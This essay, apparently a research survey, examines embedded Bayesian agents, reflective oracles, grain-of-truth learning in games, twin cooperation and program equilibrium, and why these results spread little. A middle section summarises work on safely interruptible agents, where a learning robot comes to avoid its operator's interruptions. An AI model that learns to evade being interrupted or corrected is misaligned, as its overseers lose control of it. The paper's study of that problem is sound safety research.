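AIXI's hypotheses are environments, which predict the agent's observations given its actions. The Google team instead uses universes as hypotheses. A universe $\lambda$ also assigns probabilities to the agent's actions, so an agent with a prior over universes is uncertain about what it will do.

Let $h$ be the history so far, $w(\lambda \mid h)$ the current weight of universe $\lambda$, and $\rho$ the mixture of all universes. If the agent considers action $a$, its forecast for the next percept $e$ is

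$$\rho(e \mid h a) = \sum_\lambda w(\lambda \mid h a)\,\lambda(e \mid h a), \qquad w(\lambda \mid h a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}.$$

The fraction on the right, which AIXI's forecast lacks, shifts weight towards universes in which the agent would take action $a$. The other agents may behave differently in those universes, so the agent's choice is evidence about theirs even if it has no effect on them.

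The agent then picks the action with the highest expected reward under these forecasts, as evidential decision theory recommends. One version plans only its present action and predicts its later ones. This version follows the same rule that Wyeth proposed for an embedded agent, and the team reached it independently.

If the prior treats the agent and its environment as unrelated, the agent behaves just like an ordinary Bayesian agent. What matters is how far the prior links the two. For a universe made up of the agent's policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$, the team measure the link by

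$$S = \log \frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)},$$

where $w(\pi)$ is the total weight of universes with that policy and $w(\nu)$ the total weight of universes with that environment. A positive value means that the prior considers the combination more likely than it would if the two were independent.

Simplicity-based priors contain such links automatically. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe. Two unrelated agents of this size take about 2,000 bits, but two copies take little more than 1,000, because the second description only has to refer to the first. The team prove that every prior of Solomonoff's kind links some policies and environments in this way, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong.

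Such a link can make learning faster. In a world with two copies, the bound on the total forecasting error is about $1{,}000 \ln 2$, or 693, if the agent has a single prior over universes, and about twice that if it has separate priors for itself and its environment. These are only upper bounds, and the linked prior's bound is the higher one in worlds where the agents are unusually dissimilar. The linked prior's forecasts are never worse on average than those of the separate priors when worlds are weighted by the linked prior.

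This advantage may not last. Wyeth showed that, with a reflective oracle, a joint mixture and a combination of separate mixtures agree up to a constant factor. The team note that a strongly linked prior can produce exactly the same forecasts as an unlinked one. Both kinds of agent eventually predict what actually happens. They may still disagree about actions they never take, and the team's results on cooperation depend on such actions.

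### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Suppose an agent knows it is playing one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In the team's version, each player earns 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 3 and the other earns nothing.

In a Nash equilibrium, each player takes the other's strategy as fixed. Defecting then earns one more point whatever the other does, so both defect. An agent that treats its choice as evidence of its copy's choice compares only the outcomes in which both choose the same action. Mutual cooperation earns 2 and mutual defection earns 1, so the agent cooperates.

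An agent can learn to cooperate with a copy of itself without being told that it faces one. Suppose two identical agents play repeated rounds, and each cares only about the current round. Each gives probability $\alpha$ to its opponent being a copy, and the rest to opponents drawn independently from a prior over deterministic policies. Cooperating earns one point more than defecting against a copy and one point less against an independent opponent, so each agent cooperates once it believes its opponent is more likely than not to be a copy.

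At first this may be far from the case, and both agents defect. But every identical move is evidence that they are copies, because an independent opponent might have done something else. Let $m_k$ be the probability that a policy drawn from the prior would defect in each of the first $k$ rounds against a defector. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m_k}.$$

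For example, let $\alpha$ be 0.1. Suppose that 5% of the prior is on policies that always defect against a defector, and that half of the remaining policies switch to cooperation in each round.

| Rounds of mutual defection | Probability that an independent opponent would have defected throughout | Probability of a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.100 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.175 | Defect |
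| 2 | 0.288 | 0.279 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.169 | 0.397 | Defect |
| 4 | 0.109 | 0.504 | Cooperate |

Both agents switch to cooperation in the fifth round. Few independent opponents would have switched in exactly that round, so the probability that the opponent is a copy jumps to about 0.79, and the agents keep cooperating. If $\alpha$ had been 0.04, the probability would have levelled off at about 0.45, and they would have defected forever.

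The agents' cooperation depends on their prior as well as on the facts. Suppose the opponent is a stranger whose program is to defect four times and then always cooperate. The agent sees the same moves as it would against a copy of itself, so it cooperates too and earns 2 points a round. It never learns that it could earn 3 by defecting.

### What the new equilibria require

The team call the stable outcome of such play a subjective embedded equilibrium. Every agent's policy must be a best response to its beliefs about the universe, and those beliefs must correctly predict what happens. The team prove that, in known repeated games, embedded agents with a grain of truth approach such an equilibrium. For every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a time after which, with probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the agents' beliefs about the rest of the game are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. These beliefs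 must also give every possible action positive probability, because the forecast for an action with zero probability would be undefined.

An agent that is certain it will cooperate gives defection probability zero, so it can't forecast the result of defecting by ordinary conditioning. The team instead define this forecast as a limit. Suppose the agent gives mutual cooperation a probability of $1-\epsilon$ and mutual defection the remaining $\epsilon$. For any $\epsilon > 0$, it expects the other agent to defect if it does, and this remains its forecast as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. Cooperation is then its best response, and since neither agent defects, they never observe anything that contradicts this belief.

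Under a different limit, where the small probability $\epsilon$ belongs to the outcome in which only the agent defects, the agent expects 3 points from defecting, and mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. Both sets of beliefs predict the same cooperative play, so the agent can't use experience to decide between them.

The team therefore also define an embedded equilibrium, in which a common distribution over permitted universes determines what would happen after a deviation. This distribution might reflect how the agents came about, for example that they are copies. If it treats the agents as independent, every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium. If it treats them as twins, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium too. When all the agents have the same mixture over universes, their play approaches a pattern consistent with an embedded equilibrium. If their mixtures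 differ, the team's general guarantee covers only the subjective version.

The contrast with ordinary Bayesian agents is smaller when agents don't know the rules of the game. An ordinary agent can consider an environment that repeats its move, and the team show that it also learns to cooperate with its twin if it gives this hypothesis enough weight at the start, though it wrongly believes that its own cooperation causes the twin's. The team consider the copying environment ad hoc, whereas the twin hypothesis follows from a preference for simple worlds. But a program that repeats a move is also short, so a simplicity-based prior would favour it too. The new forms of cooperation are therefore unavailable only to ordinary agents who know that the players choose independently.

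Dogmatic beliefs also become a problem again when the game is unknown. The team prove that any combination of deterministic policies, in any environment, is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. Embedded agents can also fall into an additional trap, because they may treat a departure from their usual policy as evidence that they live in a universe with low rewards. The team leave it to future work to adapt Thompson sampling, the remedy Leike and colleagues used, to embedded agents.

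### How the reflective class supplies the grain of truth

Apart from the twins and a few other small examples, the results so far assume a grain of truth. The team first provides one by extending the reflective class from environments to universes. They encode actions and percepts as bit strings and let programs with access to a reflective oracle generate the whole sequence. Completion and dominance then work as in the 2016 construction, so the universal mixture is again one of its own hypotheses.

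The team then show that a program with the oracle can act as an embedded agent that uses this mixture. If several such agents interact in a computable environment, a single program can run all of them together with the environment. Each agent therefore gives positive weight to the hypothesis that describes their universe.

The convergence theorem now applies without separately assuming a grain of truth. The result is a correlated version of the subjective embedded equilibrium, because in unknown games each agent sees only its own percepts, and these private histories can be related. Since the theorem is subjective, it ensures that agents forecast actual play accurately, but they may still hold dogmatic beliefs about actions they don't take.

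The team describe this part of their work as a minimal extension of the earlier papers by Fallenstein, Leike, Wyeth and their colleagues. They take several definitions and a theorem about completion from the 2025 paper. The Google paper's guarantees for agents that plan without a fixed horizon depend on reflective oracles.

### The reflective universal inductor

The team also wanted an alternative because they disliked how a reflective oracle treats programs that never stop. The oracle divides the missing probability of these programs arbitrarily, which affects the mixture's forecasts. The team consider this a conceptual flaw in a universal predictor, although they add that the usual error bounds still hold.

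Their alternative, the reflective universal inductor, leaves out the missing probability. It is a mixture $\rho$ over programs that can query an oracle about $\rho$, but not about individual programs. Given a bit $b$, a threshold $p$ and a history $h$, the oracle reports whether $\rho(b \mid h)$ is greater than $p$. It must answer correctly unless the two are equal, in which case it may randomise.

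A program that outputs the opposite of the forecast shows how this works. It queries the oracle on whether $\rho$ gives a 1 a probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Suppose the program has weight 0.2 in the mixture, and the other programs contribute 0.45 to the probability of a 1 and 0.35 to that of a 0. If the oracle always answered yes, the total probability of a 1 would be 0.45, so the answer should have been no. If it always answered no, the total would be 0.65, so the answer should have been yes. The oracle is consistent only if it answers yes with probability 3/4. The program then outputs 1 a quarter of the time, and the total is $0.45 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$, exactly the threshold.

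If the other programs had contributed 0.7 to the probability of a 1, the oracle would have answered yes every time, and the defiant program would have output 0. The inductor would then have forecast poorly, but it would have given the defiant program more weight after the result.

The team prove that such an inductor exists for every universal prior that a program can approximate from below. Its forecasts converge to the truth in every universe in its class. A program can approximate any of its forecasts to a chosen precision with a limited number of queries, using the same kind of binary search that completion uses.

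However, each program must have a preset limit on the number of queries it makes per bit of output. An agent that plans over an infinite future could need infinitely many queries, so agents that use the inductor can only plan approximately and for a limited number of steps. The team lets these agents plan further ahead and more accurately over time, and proves that they still approach a subjective equilibrium.

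Another drawback is that all the agents must have the same prior, because it is built into the oracle. This makes the assumption of a shared oracle even stronger. The inductor may not solve the problem of choosing among equilibria either, because the team don't know whether a prior determines a unique inductor. If a prior allows several, the choice between them could again decide which of two technical standards a pair of firms adopts.

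The inductor is easier to compare with existing AI systems because many agents can rely on one general predictor, much as developers build many agents on the same language model. Wyeth places it about halfway between a reflective version of Solomonoff's predictor and logical induction. But it is no closer to running on a computer. The team describe all their universal agents as incomputable, and think that any practical approximation will probably lose the grain of truth. They leave open how much of the theory would still hold without it.

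### How the team reached reflective oracles

In an online discussion, one of the team said they had been interested in multi-agent learning, self-modelling and theory of mind (the ability to reason about what others believe). They found these ideas hard to formalise, and their search for suitable tools eventually led them to AIXI and reflective oracles. The paper took about a year's work.

The Google researchers drew on Kalai and Lehrer's papers from the 1990s, Leike's work on reflective oracles, and their own group's neuroscience-inspired experiments with systems that predict their own actions. An informal survey of embedded agency by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI also influenced them. They describe themselves as somewhat outside the online community where much of the discussion of agent foundations takes place.

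They also said they hadn't known of the 2025 paper by Wyeth and colleagues, because most of their work was done before it appeared that August. Wyeth was in contact with them in the months before the team published, and they used some of his recent results in the final version. The two groups separately reached the idea of a joint model with a grain of truth. The team said afterwards that they were starting to collaborate more closely with Wyeth.

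On this account, the paper is stronger evidence of uptake than a citation would be, because the team had a problem of its own, looked for a solution and found it in the older work. The paper also shows that a shared interest in learning agents can bring together Kalai and Lehrer's economics, universal AI and machine learning.

But the team had some ties to the field. Twelve of the thirteen authors belong to Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team. The thirteenth is Hutter, the creator of AIXI, who works at Google DeepMind and also co-wrote the 2025 paper with Wyeth. It is unclear whether the others came across reflective oracles before he joined them. Demski and Garrabrant, who influenced the team, also connect it to MIRI, where reflective oracles began.

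The paper is also evidence more about theory than about practice. Its agents update a prior over all universes by Bayes' rule, whereas developers train language models by gradually adjusting their parameters on large datasets. The team see a resemblance because a language model acting as an agent also predicts both its own actions and its observations. They suggest that agents built on the same model could use their similarity to coordinate with little communication. But they regard training networks to reliably approximate the Bayesian predictor as an open problem.

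The team acknowledge a remaining obstacle that game theorists would recognise: reflective oracles and their own inductor both give agents a kind of "precomputed consistency", because the shared oracle fixes in advance how their predictions fit together. They want future methods to achieve approximately consistent predictions without this precomputation, so that agents from different sources could learn to coordinate when they meet. If such methods succeed, agents may not need reflective oracles, though the oracles will have helped to define the goal.

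## Which explanation of the limited uptake fits the record

Apart from the Google team, hardly anyone outside the original circle has used reflective oracles in ten years. Nobody appears to have studied why, so every explanation is an inference from who published what, and where.

Four explanations seem plausible, and more than one may be true. They make different predictions about who ignores the theorem and what would change that.

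| Explanation | What one would expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| The theorem answers a question that game theorists do not ask | Game theorists who know the theorem set it aside and give reasons, such as the shared oracle |
| It yields no algorithm | Machine-learning researchers ignore it but use related results that apply to real programs |
| The communities share too few venues, terms and people | Game theorists working on the same problem do not mention it even to reject it, and most users have ties to its authors |
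| The authors left before a complete version existed | Use picks up once a complete version appears and someone promotes it |

Comparing the theorem with three other results helps to distinguish these explanations, although each result differs from the theorem in several ways.

### A paper from the same conference

The 2016 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence also accepted a paper by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Leike had just joined. Armstrong was also a research associate at MIRI, which announced both papers. Orseau had co-written the companion paper on Thompson sampling that the grain-of-truth result relies on. The two papers therefore started with much the same contacts and publicity.

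Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked how to stop a learning agent from learning to avoid, or to seek, interruptions by a human operator. Their answer uses a difference between two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward to expect after action $a$ in state $s$. When the agent receives a reward $r$ and reaches a new state $s'$, each algorithm moves the estimate towards a target:

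$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad\quad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}}),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Q-learning assumes that the best action will follow, while Sarsa uses the action that actually followed, even if the operator forced it.

Suppose a robot chooses each morning between indoor work worth 8 and a trip outdoors. Completing the trip is worth 10 and turning back is worth 4, but the operator makes the robot turn back half the time. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning values the trip at 10, so the robot keeps going out. Sarsa values it at 7 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, where nobody interrupts it. Updating Sarsa with the action the robot would have chosen itself fixes this.

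Newspapers described the paper as Google's "big red button" for dangerous AI. Other researchers soon extended the idea to several agents that learn together, and presented their work at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In *Interruptibility*, a wiki entry from February 2017, Yudkowsky called the paper groundbreaking and described its topic as a part of corrigibility "as seen from a machine learning paradigm". Corrigibility is the problem of designing an agent that lets its creators correct their mistakes.

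This comparison supports the explanation that the grain-of-truth theorem spread little because it yields no algorithm. Readers of Orseau and Armstrong's paper could apply its result to programs they already used. That paper also covers ideal, uncomputable agents, which are much closer to AIXI, but the NeurIPS work took up the part about ordinary learners.

The comparison also counts against two other explanations, at least for machine learning. *Safely Interruptible Agents* was a conference paper, so a result can spread without a journal version. It also came from the same small circle, so that circle could reach machine-learning researchers when it had something they could use. However, a stop button is easier to explain in a headline than a class of strategies that contains its own best replies, and Google's name must have helped, so these two factors may explain some of the difference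 in attention.

### Why economists could use a theorem without an algorithm

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem is no more useful to a programmer than the reflective-oracle theorem, because it assumes a grain of truth, but economists still took it up. By 3 November 2024, CitEc, which tracks citations within economics, had counted 222 citations of the paper and its earlier versions combined.

The economics index IDEAS lists works that cite Kalai and Lehrer. Judging by their titles, many continue the theory or test its limits. Peyton Young and Yehuda Levy both wrote about the limits of rational learning, and Drew Fudenberg and Kevin He wrote about learning in signalling games. Alvin Roth and Ido Erev compared simple models of learning with data from experiments. Some works are on more distant subjects, such as whether private investors learn from their mistakes or the supply of corn stalks for biomass,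 and presumably mention the theorem in passing.

The lack of an algorithm therefore can't explain by itself why game theorists have not used the reflective-oracle result, because an economist can study why people end up in equilibrium without building any agents. The lack of an algorithm matters much more in machine learning, where researchers have to build the agents.

The other three explanations all fit this case. Kalai and Lehrer answered a question that economists already cared about, and published the answer in *Econometrica*, a leading economics journal. They also kept working on the subject for years. CitEc lists versions of their paper from 1990 onwards, three years before the journal published it, and follow-up papers from 1993 to 1995 on subjective equilibrium and on how beliefs converge. Nearly everyone who wrote the 2016 paper had moved on to other subjects within a year.

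### Players who read each other's source code

The program equilibrium model is evidence that game theorists don't dislike idealised computer programs as players. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) proposed a simple program for the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. With the payoffs used earlier, two copies earn 3 points each. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and earns at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, a type of result that shows how many outcomes equilibrium allows. In equilibrium, players can obtain any payoffs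 the game makes possible, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit that player to.

Requiring an exact copy is fragile, because an extra space in one program could end the cooperation. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) instead proposes a program that simulates its opponent. With a small probability $\varepsilon$ it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program against its own code and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, the simulation eventually ends because each level stops with probability $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ they need about 20 levels on average, and both cooperate. An opponent that always defects averages only $0.05 \times 4 + 0.95 \times 1 = 1.15$ points.

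This is the same regress that reflective oracles remove, but here a biased coin is enough. The method is less general, because it works only for programs designed to stop, while a reflective oracle covers every program that can query it.

Work on program equilibrium has moved between computer science and game theory for two decades. Tennenholtz did his research in Stanford's computer science department, published it in *Games and Economic Behavior*, and cited game theorists' work on repeated games and on finite automata that play the prisoner's dilemma. Fortnow, a complexity theorist, made payoffs shrink as programs take longer to run in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, which appeared in the same Northwestern University series as many of Ehud Kalai's papers. Kalai and colleagues proved a folk theorem for players who can make their commitments conditional on one another's.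 CitEc had counted 43 citations for that paper by November 2024.

The computer scientists van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge then published *Program equilibrium* (2013) in the *International Journal of Game Theory*, which presented a method for programs that reason about each other. They called program equilibrium one of the "most ingenious and potentially far-reaching applications" of computer science in game theory.

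More recent work is often motivated by AI. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) extends the theory of programs like Oesterheld's and notes that traditional concepts may matter less for AI agents that can read each other's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests language models in such games and provides code to reproduce the results. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) also considers players with only partial access to each other's programs.

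Program equilibrium had nearly every advantage that the reflective-oracle theorem lacked. Work on it addressed a question game theorists had, appeared in their journals, and used programs of a few lines. Because these advantages came together, its success can't show which mattered most, but it does weaken two arguments.

One explanation is that game theorists reject any model that needs prior coordination. But Tennenholtz's program equilibrium requires players to submit exactly the same text, which is a strong demand, and researchers continued the work by looking for less fragile programs. The comparison is imperfect because program equilibrium doesn't claim to explain how players learn, and assuming coordination at the start is harder to justify in a theory of learning.

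AI safety researchers could take part in this literature, which game theorists read, contrary to the other argument, that they had no way into it. Oesterheld's article appeared in *Theory and Decision*, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on AI safety, hosts a copy. The name "open-source game theory" comes from colleagues working with Andrew Critch and from Critch himself, who had presented reflective oracles as a highlight of MIRI's work in 2017.

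Program equilibrium was also slow to catch on. Van der Hoek and colleagues credit the idea to a 1988 article by J. V. Howard, published sixteen years before Tennenholtz's formal version. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the broader idea of conditional commitment to Thomas Schelling in 1956. Ten years without a game-theoretic paper on reflective oracles is therefore not unusual enough to show that game theorists have rejected the idea.

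### What game theorists wrote about the same problem

More direct evidence comes from game theorists who worked on Bayesian learning after 2016. In 2022 Norman still regarded matching pennies as a problem for Bayesian players and did not mention reflective oracles, although Leike and colleagues had claimed to solve this case six years earlier.

If Norman had known the reflective-oracle result and thought it irrelevant, he would probably have given it at least a footnote, as he did for a similar result by Yuichi Noguchi. Noguchi showed in 2015 that suitable priors lead Bayesian players close to equilibrium in games with slightly perturbed payoffs. Norman explains that the perturbation keeps this from being a counterexample to his claim about matching pennies. The reflective class needs the same kind of explanation, but he gives none. Most likely, he hadn't come across the reflective-oracle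 result. This inference rests on one author's silence, though Kang's 2026 survey of Bayesian learning also omits reflective oracles.

Norman's discussion of Noguchi also bears on whether the theorem answers the wrong question. Noguchi designed his priors to contain a procedure for random search and testing, much like Foster and Young's. Norman counts this as progress, so a specially designed prior is not enough to make a game theorist dismiss a result. But Noguchi's players don't need a common oracle, which is the part of the reflective construction that game theorists have most reason to question.

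Norman calls the grain of truth "a weakened form of the coordination in beliefs required by Nash equilibrium". He says research on learning in games is largely a response to criticism of such coordination. A reader who agrees would probably ask what a shared oracle explains. So the separation between the communities is the better explanation for the silence so far. The objection about the wrong question is a prediction of how game theorists might respond if they read the theorem.

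Unfamiliar terms can't account for much of the separation. The 2016 paper used Kalai and Lehrer's phrase "grain of truth" in its title and included a short dictionary, which Wyeth and colleagues reprinted. The dictionary translates "agent" as "player", "reward" as "payoff" and "stochastic policy" as "mixed strategy", for example. The greater obstacle was probably that few game theorists had reason to open the paper.

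The 2025 paper has a title that a game theorist would recognise, but its announcement addressed other readers. In *New paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth problem*, Wyeth recommends it to people interested in reflective oracles, particularly those interested in or researching reflective versions of AIXI.

The explanation that the authors left too early is harder to judge. A long version appeared in Leike's thesis within months of the conference. The Google team did most of its work before the 2025 paper appeared, so the older material was enough for determined readers. But the thesis, like the conference paper, presents the solution as a class of environments. A game theorist who wanted Kalai and Lehrer's result for ordinary Bayesian players had no complete proof to cite until August 2025.

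Use within universal AI has increased since then. Kim and Lee applied the result in 2026, as did Kusum. Wyeth was in contact with all three, so an active advocate may have mattered as much as the complete proofs. Use in economics has not increased in the same way, but one year is a short time in a field where reviewing a single article can take that long.

On this record, the lack of an algorithm best explains the limited use in machine learning. In game theory, the best explanation is the lack of contact, and the missing proof for Bayesian players probably limited uptake further. No game theorist has published a response to the theorem, so the explanation that it also answers the wrong question is still untested.

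### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A game-theory journal's review of the 2025 paper would provide such a response. If referees accepted the paper and game theorists then began to use it, the earlier neglect would look like the result of limited contact with the work and incomplete proofs. If they understood the proofs but rejected the shared oracle as an explanation of equilibrium, their rejection would support the view that the theorem answers the wrong question. Objections to uncomputability would be more surprising, given how economists received Kalai and Lehrer's work.

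The paper was under review in April 2025. Van der Hoek and colleagues waited just under a year for acceptance, so eighteen months without publication is slow but is weak evidence of the referees' opinion. Referee reports usually stay private, so a published reply or a follow-up paper by a game theorist may be the first usable evidence.

For machine learning, the test would be whether researchers adopted an algorithm with error bounds. A player might use it to verify, after a known amount of computation, that its strategy is within 0.05 of a best reply in some restricted class of games. The class must be restricted because no program can bound the error for a full reflective oracle. If researchers adopted the algorithm, the lack of one was probably the obstacle. If it was fast enough but they kept to self-play and similar methods, the reason for the limited uptake would be that they didn't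 need the guarantee.

An experiment could show whether they have such a need, but only if it involves a prediction that simpler methods miss. An experiment in which reflective agents learned to mix heads and tails in matching pennies would prove little. Norman's approach does not cover that game, but he points out that a much simpler method, stochastic fictitious play, already gets close to equilibrium in it. In stochastic fictitious play, players respond to the past frequencies of each other's moves, with some randomness in their choices.

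Coordination in an unfamiliar game might be a better test. Suppose two agents from different developers must choose between technical standards A and B, and each earns 1 point if they match. If they choose independently and have no reason to prefer either standard, they match half the time in the first round, when they have no past play to learn from. If both consult and trust the same predictor, they could match every time.

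The agents would need different training, so that shared habits could not explain their coordination. A control group would use separately trained predictors of equal accuracy. If only the agents with the common predictor coordinated, that would suggest that the shared oracle is more than a mathematical convenience and is a condition designers can choose to provide. A failure to coordinate would be harder to interpret, because the theory also permits a common predictor under which both agents choose at random.
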